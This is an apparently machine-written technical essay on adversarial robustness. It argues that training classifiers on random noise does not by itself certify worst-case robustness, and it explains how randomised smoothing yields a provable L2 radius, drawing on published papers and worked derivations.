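# Does training on randomised inputs give provable robustness against worst-case perturbations?

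## Random noise, worst-case changes and what counts as a guarantee

Neural networks that classify photographs or film reviews learn from labelled examples, and engineers often alter those examples at random before training. They add a little static to an image, or mask and replace some words of a text, and keep the label unchanged. This is called noise training, or noise augmentation, and it tends to make a network's answers more stable when similar noise appears later. The stronger hope is that it also provides a mathematical guarantee that no small change to an input, even one chosen to do the most harm, will alter the network's answer.

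### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. If x is a colour image, it is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, each assigned to one class, and a decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. The margin of a data point is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently.

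Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that, for every network they studied, they could push correctly classified images across a decision boundary with changes a person would hardly notice. They called these altered images adversarial examples. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. They moved every colour value up or down by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, choosing each direction based on how the network's error responded to that value. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as a caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records.

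How small such a change is depends on the ruler. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use:

- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. For the panda it is one brightness step, 1/255 of the full range.
- L2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change: square the change in each coordinate, add up the squares and take the root. One step on each of 150,528 values comes to about 1.5, on a scale where one value going from fully off to fully on counts as 1.
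- L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ, which for images usually means the number of pixels. For the panda that is practically all of them.

A change can be tiny by one measure and as large as possible by another. An L2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

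Changes to text need to be measured by L0 distance because language models read text as tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and one can replace a token with another but cannot change it slightly. In an example from *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), an attack program replaced "poor" with "short", "bad" with "tough" and "pointless" with "superfluous" in a disappointed review of a Mel Gibson film. The classifier's output changed from negative to positive, at an L0 distance of 3 words.

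Swapping only a few words can change what a text means. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, examined four word-swapping attacks on BERT, a language model from Google, partly by asking people to judge individual swaps. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed had changed the meaning. When the meaning changes, the old label may no longer be right, so a classifier that changes its answer may not have made a mistake. Every claim of robustness therefore needs a stated set of allowed changes, and for text, the number of swapped words alone is a poor way to define that set.

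### Average case and worst case

Take an input x with true label y, and let δ be a change to it. If δ is random, drawn from Gaussian noise for instance, one can ask how often the classifier goes wrong:

average-case error at x = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from the noise distribution

A low value means good average-case robustness, the term used in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023); other researchers write of probabilistic robustness. Worst-case robustness leaves no room for a rate:

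f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen distance, and r is the largest size allowed. The worst-case perturbation is the most damaging δ within that limit. For text, a set of allowed changes replaces the radius. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, give each word a list of near-synonyms and require f(x′) = y for every text x′ made by keeping each word or replacing it with one from its list. Even short lists produce an enormous number of such texts from a long review.

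*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes between what proportion of the possible changes fool the classifier and whether any such change exists. An attacker needs only one, so a classifier can still be vulnerable when the proportion is very small but not zero.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, but deliberately chosen changes with an average size of only 0.065 per pixel caused errors on all of them. They described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

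Twelve years later, the results were much the same for networks with ordinary training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, includes a standard image network trained without special precautions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. On test images that the network classified correctly, its answer stayed the same under small random changes (at most 0.03 per value) 97.64% of the time. Under four standard attacks, its accuracy was at most 0.01%.

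The gap is mostly a matter of geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works it out for the simplest case, a classifier with a flat boundary. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 in each coordinate causes an error 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number. It exceeds 2.33σ 1% of the time, so the boundary must lie at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the input, whatever the number of dimensions. But the total length of the noise grows with the dimension d, roughly as σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. A change aimed straight at the boundary can therefore fool the classifier every time, even though it is more than 20 times shorter than the random changes that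 fool it 1% of the time.

The average-case figure is still useful. Zhao argues that where nobody is attacking, keeping the failure rate below an acceptable threshold is enough, and that demanding zero failures is often unnecessary. That seems right for a camera in bad weather, but the figure gives no assurance when someone stands to gain from the error.

### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

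Nobody can check a worst-case condition by trying every change, so the common substitute is to run the best available attacks and count the inputs for which none succeeds. If an attack succeeds, it proves that the model is not robust at that input, because it finds an error at a known distance. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, since the search may have missed an error.

Defensive distillation, which trained a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, which succeeded on 100% of images. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that attack techniques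 about a decade old can still make current commercial models misread images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a strong defence to withstand future attacks within the stated limits too, and resisting past attacks, however many, cannot establish that.

A certificate guarantees robustness for one input by proving that no allowed change alters the prediction. The certified radius is the size of change up to which the proof holds. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) explains how a certificate differs logically from a score against an attack. A single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes the certificate, whereas one more adversarial example doesn't refute a score of 60%, because that score already allows for many failures.

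Some certification methods are exact, meaning they determine whether a harmful change exists within the radius. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods either prove that an input is safe or return no answer, and they may return no answer even when the input is safe. A certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the margin, often a conservative one. A stable prediction can also be wrong, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. The usual score is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

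Some certificates are certain because they are calculated from the network's weights, while others rely on sampling. Cohen and colleagues estimate how a network responds to noise by running it on many noisy copies of the input, and an unlucky draw can produce a radius that is too large. They limit the chance of this to 0.1% for each input, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

The 99.9% applies to the random draw behind the certificate, not to the changes an attacker might make. Unless the draw was unlucky, the certificate covers every change within the radius. A statement that 99.9% of changes are harmless would describe only the average case, and would leave an attacker one change in a thousand to look for. If the draw was unlucky, the certificate may be false, but one should expect at most ten false certificates across ten thousand inputs. That risk is small enough for most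 purposes, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was not very sensitive to the risk level they chose.

### Why noise looked promising, and three claims about it

Noise training was attractive largely for practical reasons. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, runs an attack at every step to find a damaging change to each training example, then trains on the changed example. Drawing a random change takes almost no computation. In Zhang and colleagues' PRBench timings, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 3 seconds with noise training, the same as with ordinary training, against 22 to 36 seconds with adversarial training. Noise also requires no access to the network's internals, so it works with any architecture. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier proposals that Gaussian noise might supplement or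 even replace adversarial training.

There was also an argument for this hope. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that training on every point in the allowed box around each example, or on many random points from it, should make the network insensitive to changes inside the box. But they doubted that random points would achieve this efficiently, because noise with a mean of zero has, on average, no component along any particular direction. In many cases, a random draw therefore barely moves the input towards the boundary and gives the network nothing difficult to learn from.

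People who say that noise "gives robustness" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own argument.

(a) The network trained on noise is itself robust, meaning that the single answer it gives for an input holds everywhere within some radius of that input. A proof would have to show that good performance on the changes sampled in training rules out any error within that radius, including in places that no sample came near.

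(b) A vote over noisy copies of the input is provably robust. Here the trained network serves only as a base classifier. At prediction time, a program runs it on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common class. This predictor is called the smoothed classifier. Randomised smoothing means building it and computing from its vote how large a change it provably withstands. The proof concerns the vote at one input and does not need to show that the network alone is robust. Zhao warns that the randomness does not make this an average-case result, because smoothing aims for a worst-case radius.

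(c) The whole training procedure is guaranteed to produce a robust predictor on new data. Write h for the predictor that comes out of training. The claim then has this form, with a small failure rate η:

P[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r gives h(x + δ) ≠ y ] ≤ η, for a new example (x, y)

and it should hold with high probability over the random choice of training examples and noise. A proof has to bring in the source of the data, the number of examples and the amount of noise. Certificates on a test set do not supply it. They allow an estimate of how one finished predictor will do on similar inputs, which is useful, but they come after training, and a promise about the procedure has to hold before anyone has trained anything.

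## What noise training changes in a single network

Noise training can make a network more robust even without a vote at prediction time. It flattens the network's output around the training examples, and a flatter output usually means that the decision boundary is further away. But the protection is far smaller than the length of the noise suggests, and a network that performs well on noisy inputs can still make an error very close to the clean input.

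### Noise as a penalty on slope

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does to the training objective. Let g(x) be a network's numerical output for input x, and let t be the number it should produce. Ordinary training minimises the average of ½(g(x) − t)² over the examples. Noise training adds a fresh random ξ to the input each time an example comes up, so it minimises

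noisy loss = average of ½( g(x + ξ) − t )², over examples and noise

Suppose each coordinate of ξ has mean zero and variance σ², and different coordinates are uncorrelated. If ξ is small, a quadratic function is a good stand-in for g near x:

g(x + ξ) ≈ g(x) + ξ·∇g(x) + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The gradient ∇g(x) lists the slope of g along each coordinate, and its length ‖∇g(x)‖ is the slope in the steepest direction. Now put the quadratic into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish because the noise has mean zero. Products of two different coordinates vanish because the coordinates are uncorrelated, and each ξᵢ² averages to σ². To second order, this leaves

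noisy loss ≈ ordinary loss + ½σ² × average of [ ‖∇g(x)‖² + (g(x) − t) Δg(x) ]

where Δg(x) is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of how g curves at x. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra ½ on the curvature term, apparently a slip, which makes no difference to his result.)

The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative, so it doesn't act as a penalty. Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. The function with the lowest squared error returns the average target for each input, so g(x) − t averages to zero over the targets, apart from a remainder of order σ². The term already carries a factor of σ², so what survives is of order σ⁴. That leaves

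noisy loss ≈ ordinary loss + ½σ² × average of ‖∇g(x)‖²

Penalties of this kind, on the derivatives of a function, are called Tikhonov regularisation. Up to the order of the approximation, adding noise to the inputs produces the same network as adding the slope penalty directly.

The derivation assumes that the noise has mean zero, has equal and uncorrelated variance in every coordinate, and is small enough for the quadratic to hold over the distance it covers. Bishop also assumes the limit of large datasets, a network flexible enough to reach the average target, and training that finds the minimum. For images, the small-noise assumption seems the least realistic. Even at σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away from the original, and there is no general reason to expect a deep network to behave like a quadratic over that distance. The large-data limit is also doubtful,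 since image networks often fit nearly every training example.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, instead of squared error. Bishop's result for two classes has the same form, except that the penalty becomes ‖∇p(x)‖² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to one class. If s is the score that the network converts into this probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the penalty equals p(1 − p)‖∇s(x)‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Noise training therefore does very little to reduce the slope of the score at examples the network already classifies confidently.

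A slope penalty also controls the wrong quantity for a proof. Suppose the score s(x) is positive and the class changes when the score changes sign. If the slope were at most K everywhere within some distance of x, a perturbation of length r inside that region could lower the score by at most Kr. This would certify that no perturbation in the region shorter than s(x)/K could change the class. Noise training penalises the average squared slope at the training examples, but a low average there doesn't bound the slope throughout the neighbourhood of any input, let alone a new one.

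### Random directions and the worst direction

A linear model shows how much protection to expect. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b. A change δ of length r moves it by

w·δ = r ‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between δ and w. The worst change points straight along w or against it and moves the score by r‖w‖. For a random direction, cos²θ averages exactly 1/d: the squared cosines between δ and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them. The typical movement is therefore r‖w‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388.

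Gaussian noise has length about σ√d, but most of that length lies in directions that don't affect a linear model's score. The noise typically moves the score by σ‖w‖, exactly as much as a worst-case change of length σ. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 5.54 therefore moves the score about as much as a worst-case change of length 0.1. So the noise visible in a training picture is about 55 times as large as the worst-case change that the network is learning to withstand.

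Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version that fills in the ground between random and worst-case changes. They pick m random directions and let an attacker look for the shortest damaging change that combines only those directions. For a linear classifier, with high probability, its length is about

√(d/m) × the length of the worst-case change

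An attacker limited to one random direction (m = 1) needs a change roughly √d times longer than an unrestricted attacker (m = d). Because the required length grows only with the square root of d/m, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times longer, which may still be hard to see if an image classifier has a very small margin. The constants in the theorem are close to 1 when m is at least 250, but they are loose for a single random direction, which can happen to point almost straight at the boundary or almost parallel to it.

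The theorem applies to neural networks only if the decision boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, their condition requires balls with a radius more than 15,000 times the margin. Nobody can check that for a deep network, but they tested the formula on four image networks, with subspaces ranging from all the dimensions down to a hundredth of them. The average length of the shortest damaging change was within 10% of the prediction in every case. They also built a damaging change entirely from shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the altered picture looked the same as the original. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d scaling under uniform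 and Gaussian noise for linear classifiers with random weights.

### Comparison with adversarial training, and the case of mixup

Adversarial training replaces the average over noise with a maximum, the loss at the most damaging change within a radius r. In a linear model with two classes, one can expand both losses to second order and compare them. Write y for the label, 0 or 1, and p for the probability that the model gives to class 1:

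adversarial loss ≈ ordinary loss + r |p − y| ‖w‖ + ½r² p(1 − p) ‖w‖²

noisy loss ≈ ordinary loss + ½σ² p(1 − p) ‖w‖²

The noisy loss lacks the term proportional to r, because noise with mean zero is as likely to help the classifier as to hurt it. The squared terms have the same form, but when the noise and the adversarial perturbation have the same length, r = σ√d, the squared term in the adversarial loss is d times larger. It is therefore fairly unsurprising that a random draw is a poor replacement for an attack.

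Mixup, a popular kind of random alteration, does produce the missing term. It blends two training examples into λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with a random λ between 0 and 1, and blends their labels in the same proportion. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) analyses the resulting loss. On average, blending pulls each example towards the mean of the dataset. If the data average to zero, this pull is towards the origin, and the loss gains a term proportional to |p − y| times |∇s(xᵢ)·xᵢ|. The second factor is the slope at xᵢ, times the length of xᵢ, times the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and xᵢ, so the term has the same form as the first-order term in the adversarial loss.

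Their theorem turns this into an inequality:

approximate mixup loss ≥ average over training examples of the approximate adversarial loss at radius rᵢ

rᵢ = c√d × |cos(∇s(xᵢ), xᵢ)| × average of (1 − λ)

The average uses an adjusted distribution of λ. The conditions are fairly demanding:

- There are two classes, and training uses the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.
- The score is linear without a constant term, or comes from a network whose score satisfies s(xᵢ) = ∇s(xᵢ)·xᵢ with zero second derivatives at the training points. Networks with ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and return zero otherwise) and no constant terms satisfy this almost everywhere.
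- The model already classifies every training example correctly.
- Every training input has length at least c√d, for some constant c > 0.

So a low mixup loss forces a low value of an approximate adversarial loss. This does not guarantee that the trained network is robust, because both sides of the inequality are second-order approximations, and the approximation of the adversarial loss can be badly wrong. Take a linear model with a score of 5 in favour of the correct class, and suppose an attacker can lower the score by 10. The attacked score is −5, a confident mistake with a true loss of 5.01. The second-order formula gives 0.41, which is lower than the loss of 0.69 at the decision boundary, so it wrongly suggests that the model is safe from this attack.

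The radius is also a problem because it depends on the angle between the slope and the input in the finished network, so nobody knows it before training. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 100 artificial data points, the smallest cosine of this angle rose from about 0.00002 at the start of training to 0.06 at the end. They prove a constant lower bound for logistic regression, with extra assumptions about where the minimisers of the loss lie. Even then, the theorem concerns an average over training examples, while a certificate has to hold for one particular input. They conclude only that mixup can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step. That seems to me about right as a summary of what the theorem means in practice.

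### What errors in noise imply about nearby errors

The flat-boundary example of Ford and colleagues, with its 1% error rate and its nearest error at 0.23, is one case of a general formula. In this half-space picture, where every point beyond the boundary is an error,

distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate under noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian number. It gives noise training a real mechanism: fewer errors in noise mean a more distant boundary. But the distance grows very slowly. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of one in a thousand corresponds to 0.31, one in a million to 0.48 and one in a billion to 0.60. Ford and colleagues note that even with σ = 0.6, where the noise is very heavy, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away.

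Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they looked for the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and used an attack to find the nearest error they could. Most images were close to the predicted line for both ordinarily trained and noise-trained networks. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its errors were further away than predicted.

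For individual images, the distance to an error could differ greatly from the formula's prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula gave 0.081 and the attack found an error at 0.159. For an ImageNet panda, the formula gave 0.246, but a different attack from the one used in the main comparison found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The half-space picture describes these networks well on the whole, but it does not give a reliable lower bound for any one image.

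There is also a theorem here that needs no flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Draw z from Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around an input x, and let E be the set of all points that the classifier gets wrong. If z lands in E with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then

median distance from z to E ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when E is a half-space. No assumption about the network enters. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space keeps the noisy points as far from error as possible, and any other shape brings them closer. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

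The inequality, however, bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean input x. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10-sized inputs could be right everywhere within 5.71 of x and wrong everywhere beyond. The length of Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions varies very little, so with σ = 0.1 only about 1% of noisy copies go past 5.71. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, consistent with the inequality, while the clean input is 5.71 from one. Errors in noise therefore do not prove that the clean input has an adversarial example nearby without a further assumption, such as the flat boundary.

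### A thin error region beside the clean input

A guarantee would require that few errors in noise imply no errors nearby. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it only gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A very small network is enough to show that the implication is false.

Fix an input x, whose correct class has a positive score, and a direction u of length 1. For any point z, let a = u·(z − x) be the distance travelled from x along u. Write (v)₊ for v when v is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what a ReLU unit computes. Now define the score

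s(z) = 1 − (2/w) × [ (a − c + w)₊ − 2(a − c)₊ + (a − c − w)₊ ]

The bracket is a triangular bump that is zero until a reaches c − w, rises to w at a = c, and returns to zero at c + w. The score is therefore 1 almost everywhere, falls to −1 at a = c, and is negative only in a flat slab of width w centred at distance c from x. The network needs three ReLU units.

Take c = 0.01 and w = 0.000001, and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Again only one component of the noise matters, the one along u. The chance that it falls inside the slab is approximately

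w / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−c²/2σ²) ≈ 0.000004

The network is right on 99.9996% of noisy copies, in any number of dimensions, yet a change of length 0.01 along u makes it wrong. The half-space formula would put the nearest error at about 0.45, which is 45 times too far. Making the slab thinner can reduce the error rate to any positive level without moving the nearest error, and the slab can also be moved closer to x. So for any positive μ and r, an error rate below μ in noise does not guarantee a margin of at least r without further assumptions about the shape of the boundary. An error rate of exactly zero would be enough for a network with a continuous score, because Gaussian noise has some chance of landing in every open region, but no finite sample can establish that the rate is exactly zero.

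The slab is very unlikely to affect training. The score is flat at x, so the slope penalty there is zero, and the true noisy loss rises by less than 0.00001. For their CIFAR-10 models, Ford and colleagues drew fresh noise for every image in each of 200 passes through the data. With 200 noisy copies of x, the chance that any of them lands in the slab is less than one in a thousand. The number of samples that would be enough to establish a given margin depends on what one assumes about the data and the classifier.

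I think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, because the slab needs a weight of two million and standard training discourages large weights. When Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the space around test images, many of the boundaries looked close to flat. But a proof would have to turn this expectation into a condition that someone can verify for the trained network, and noise training does not provide one. A vote over noisy copies of x would be almost unaffected by the slab, which is why the smoothed classifier is easier to certify than the network inside it.

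### Accuracy and attacks in practice

So far the noise error rate has been a given. Getting it low on new images is hard in itself. In 2019, Ford and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels, and tested each network under the noise it had trained on:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
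| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15, the network was nearly perfect on its training images but misclassified more than a fifth of the noisy test images. The errors were spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the decision boundary near those images is roughly flat, their nearest errors are at most 0.31 away.

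The stability that noise training produces can be quite specific to the noise, even in tests without an attacker. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% of heavily noisy photographs correctly. Accuracy was 10% when the same kind of noisy photographs came as compressed JPEG files, though the two versions look almost identical to the human eye. Noise training at σ = 0.1 also cut accuracy from 86% to 19% on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast.

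Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat made the fullest case for noise training as a defence against attackers in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions, usually one for each input, and leaves it easy to fool in the others. Training with Gaussian noise, they argued, covers many directions and makes the network gradually less confident as it moves away from an example. They combined the noise with a ReLU whose output is capped, so that small disturbances could not keep growing from layer to layer. They claimed only that attackers would have to make changes large enough to see.

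The √d calculation counts against the argument about directions. A random draw does perturb the input in every direction, but in a high-dimensional space its component along any given direction is very small relative to its total length.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the defence within months. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt it from the description and ran their existing L2 attack on it without any changes. For each of 1,000 test images, the attack looked for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. It succeeded every time. These are the average lengths of the changes it needed:

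| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and limited ReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The 100% success rate is not very informative on its own, because the attack could change an image by any amount, and any classifier fails if the image is changed enough. The average distance between the original and attacked images is more useful. Noise training increased it by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner found the changes no easier to see than before. The noise had σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, so the average distance grew by about 2σ in both cases. On MNIST, the increase was 0.62, while a typical noisy image was 8.4 away from the original. The linear model predicts increases on this scale, though two datasets don't establish a rule.

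Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, accepted the negative result. They trained networks to give similar answers on clean and noisy images, but expressly did not claim that this training alone was enough for robustness. Their defence also adds noise at prediction time.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports a result that seems much more favourable. A network trained on noise with σ = 0.08 kept 92.84% accuracy under attacks of length 0.15, while the same attacks reduced a network without noise training to 12.86%. The paper's explanation is that noise of typical length 4.8 expands the region covered by the training data, so that a change of length 0.15 stays well inside it. If that explanation were complete, attacks of length 1 or 2 should fail too, and the thin slab shows that being inside the region doesn't guarantee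 robustness. The half-space formula explains the result more simply. An attack of length 0.15 is a little under 2σ, so if the boundary is flat, any image with a noise error rate below about 3% should survive it. I read the experiment as good evidence that noise training can stop very small attacks, which is consistent with what Carlini and Wagner found.

Adversarial training protects against attackers better than noise training does. Ford and colleagues found that both methods increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training increased the first more, and adversarial training increased the second more. In their attack tests, noise training brought a moderate improvement and adversarial training a larger one. Carlini and Wagner also noted that adversarial training increases the change needed to fool a network by much more than the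 defence they had broken did.

A real network can also gain worst-case robustness under one distance measure while becoming worse at handling noise, which is the opposite of what happens with the thin slab. Ford and colleagues tested a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small L-infinity changes, apparently because it learned to turn grey values into black or white at a threshold. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a network with ordinary training. When the noise instead completely altered a random 20% of the pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%.

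Perhaps the best case for the single network comes from Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*. They attacked noise-trained networks for four image datasets, both on their own and with a vote over noisy copies of the input, using 20-step attacks suited to each version. At small noise levels, the two versions kept similar accuracy, and for some datasets the accuracy curves almost overlapped. Much of the resistance that people credit to the vote may therefore come from the training. But a 20-step attack is a weak test of a worst-case claim, and the single network had no certified radius to guarantee robustness against stronger attacks.

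## How a vote over noisy copies yields a proven radius

The thin slab of misclassified inputs that makes a single network vulnerable has little effect on a vote over noisy copies of the input. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues gave an exact formula for a distance within which the result of the vote cannot change.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

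g(x) = the class c with the largest P[ f(x + ε) = c ]

Call the winning class A and its share of the vote pA, and let pB be the largest share of any other class. These shares are exact probabilities, the ones an endless supply of noisy copies would reveal. The theorem is that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

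Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies A. If the other 10% all go to one rival class, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the strongest rival gets only 5%, the radius rises to 0.73. A class can also be certified with less than half the votes. For example, 40% against 10% for the strongest rival gives a radius of 0.26. The radius grows in proportion to σ if the vote shares stay the same, but they usually change because heavier noise makes an image harder to classify.

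### Finding the worst base classifier

In the two-class case, let S be the set of points that f assigns to class A. The only fact about f that the proof uses is that a noisy copy of x lands in S with probability at least pA. An attacker who moves the input from x to x + δ also shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The next step is to find how small the probability of landing in S could become after this shift, over all sets S consistent with that fact.

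To find the worst set, compare how densely the two clouds cover a point z:

density around x + δ / density around x = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² )

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. A classifier designed to lose A's votes after the move would assign A the points with the smallest ratio, because their probability after the move is lowest relative to their probability before it. These points form a half-space H whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Placing the boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x gives H a probability of exactly pA before the move.

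Any set S that has at least as much probability as H before the move also has at least as much after it. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. The ratio is at least t at points in S but not in H, and at most t at points in H but not in S. Before the move, the first group has at least as much probability as the second, because S has at least as much as H. The move multiplies the first group's probability by at least t and the second group's by at most t, so S still has at least as much probability as H. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

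Only the direction of δ now matters. The new cloud's centre is ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so A's share after the move is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). That completes the proof for two classes. With more classes, the same argument in reverse shows that no rival's share can rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and A stays ahead of all of them as long as ‖δ‖ < R.

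The two-class radius is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance from an input to a flat decision boundary, with pA in place of 1 − μ. They assumed a flat boundary for a single network, whose nearest error could be much closer if the assumption was wrong. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the vote's decision boundary for any base classifier.

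The proof also limits the slope, which noise training could not do. When the input moves by δ, Φ⁻¹(A's share) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so its slope is at most 1/σ everywhere, however steep the network is. Cohen and colleagues note that two other groups published this more general version in 2019.

### Why the radius cannot be larger without more information

The half-space classifier in the proof is a valid base classifier that produces the observed shares at x, and moving even slightly further than R towards its boundary changes the result of the vote. A formula that uses only pA and pB must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot certify a longer step. Cohen and colleagues proved this for every direction and any number of classes. The set of changes that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands is therefore exactly an L2 ball, which is why the result transfers badly to L-infinity distance.

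The smoothed version of a two-class linear classifier gives the same answers as the original, and R equals the true margin. For other classifiers, the vote can be much more robust than its certificate. One example is the CIFAR-10-sized classifier that is right everywhere within 5.71 of x and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, about 99% of noisy copies are classified correctly, so R is 0.23. But the vote holds until the input has moved by about 1.4, when half of the noisy copies lie more than 5.71 from x. The unsmoothed classifier has a still larger margin of 5.71, so smoothing can reduce robustness even as it makes some of it provable. Certifying a radius above 0.23 would require knowing something about the classifier's shape, which nobody knows for a deep network.

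### Overlap between noise distributions

The proof uses only the network's vote shares and two noise distributions, one around the clean input and one around the changed input. The argument therefore works for other kinds of noise and input, including lists of tokens.

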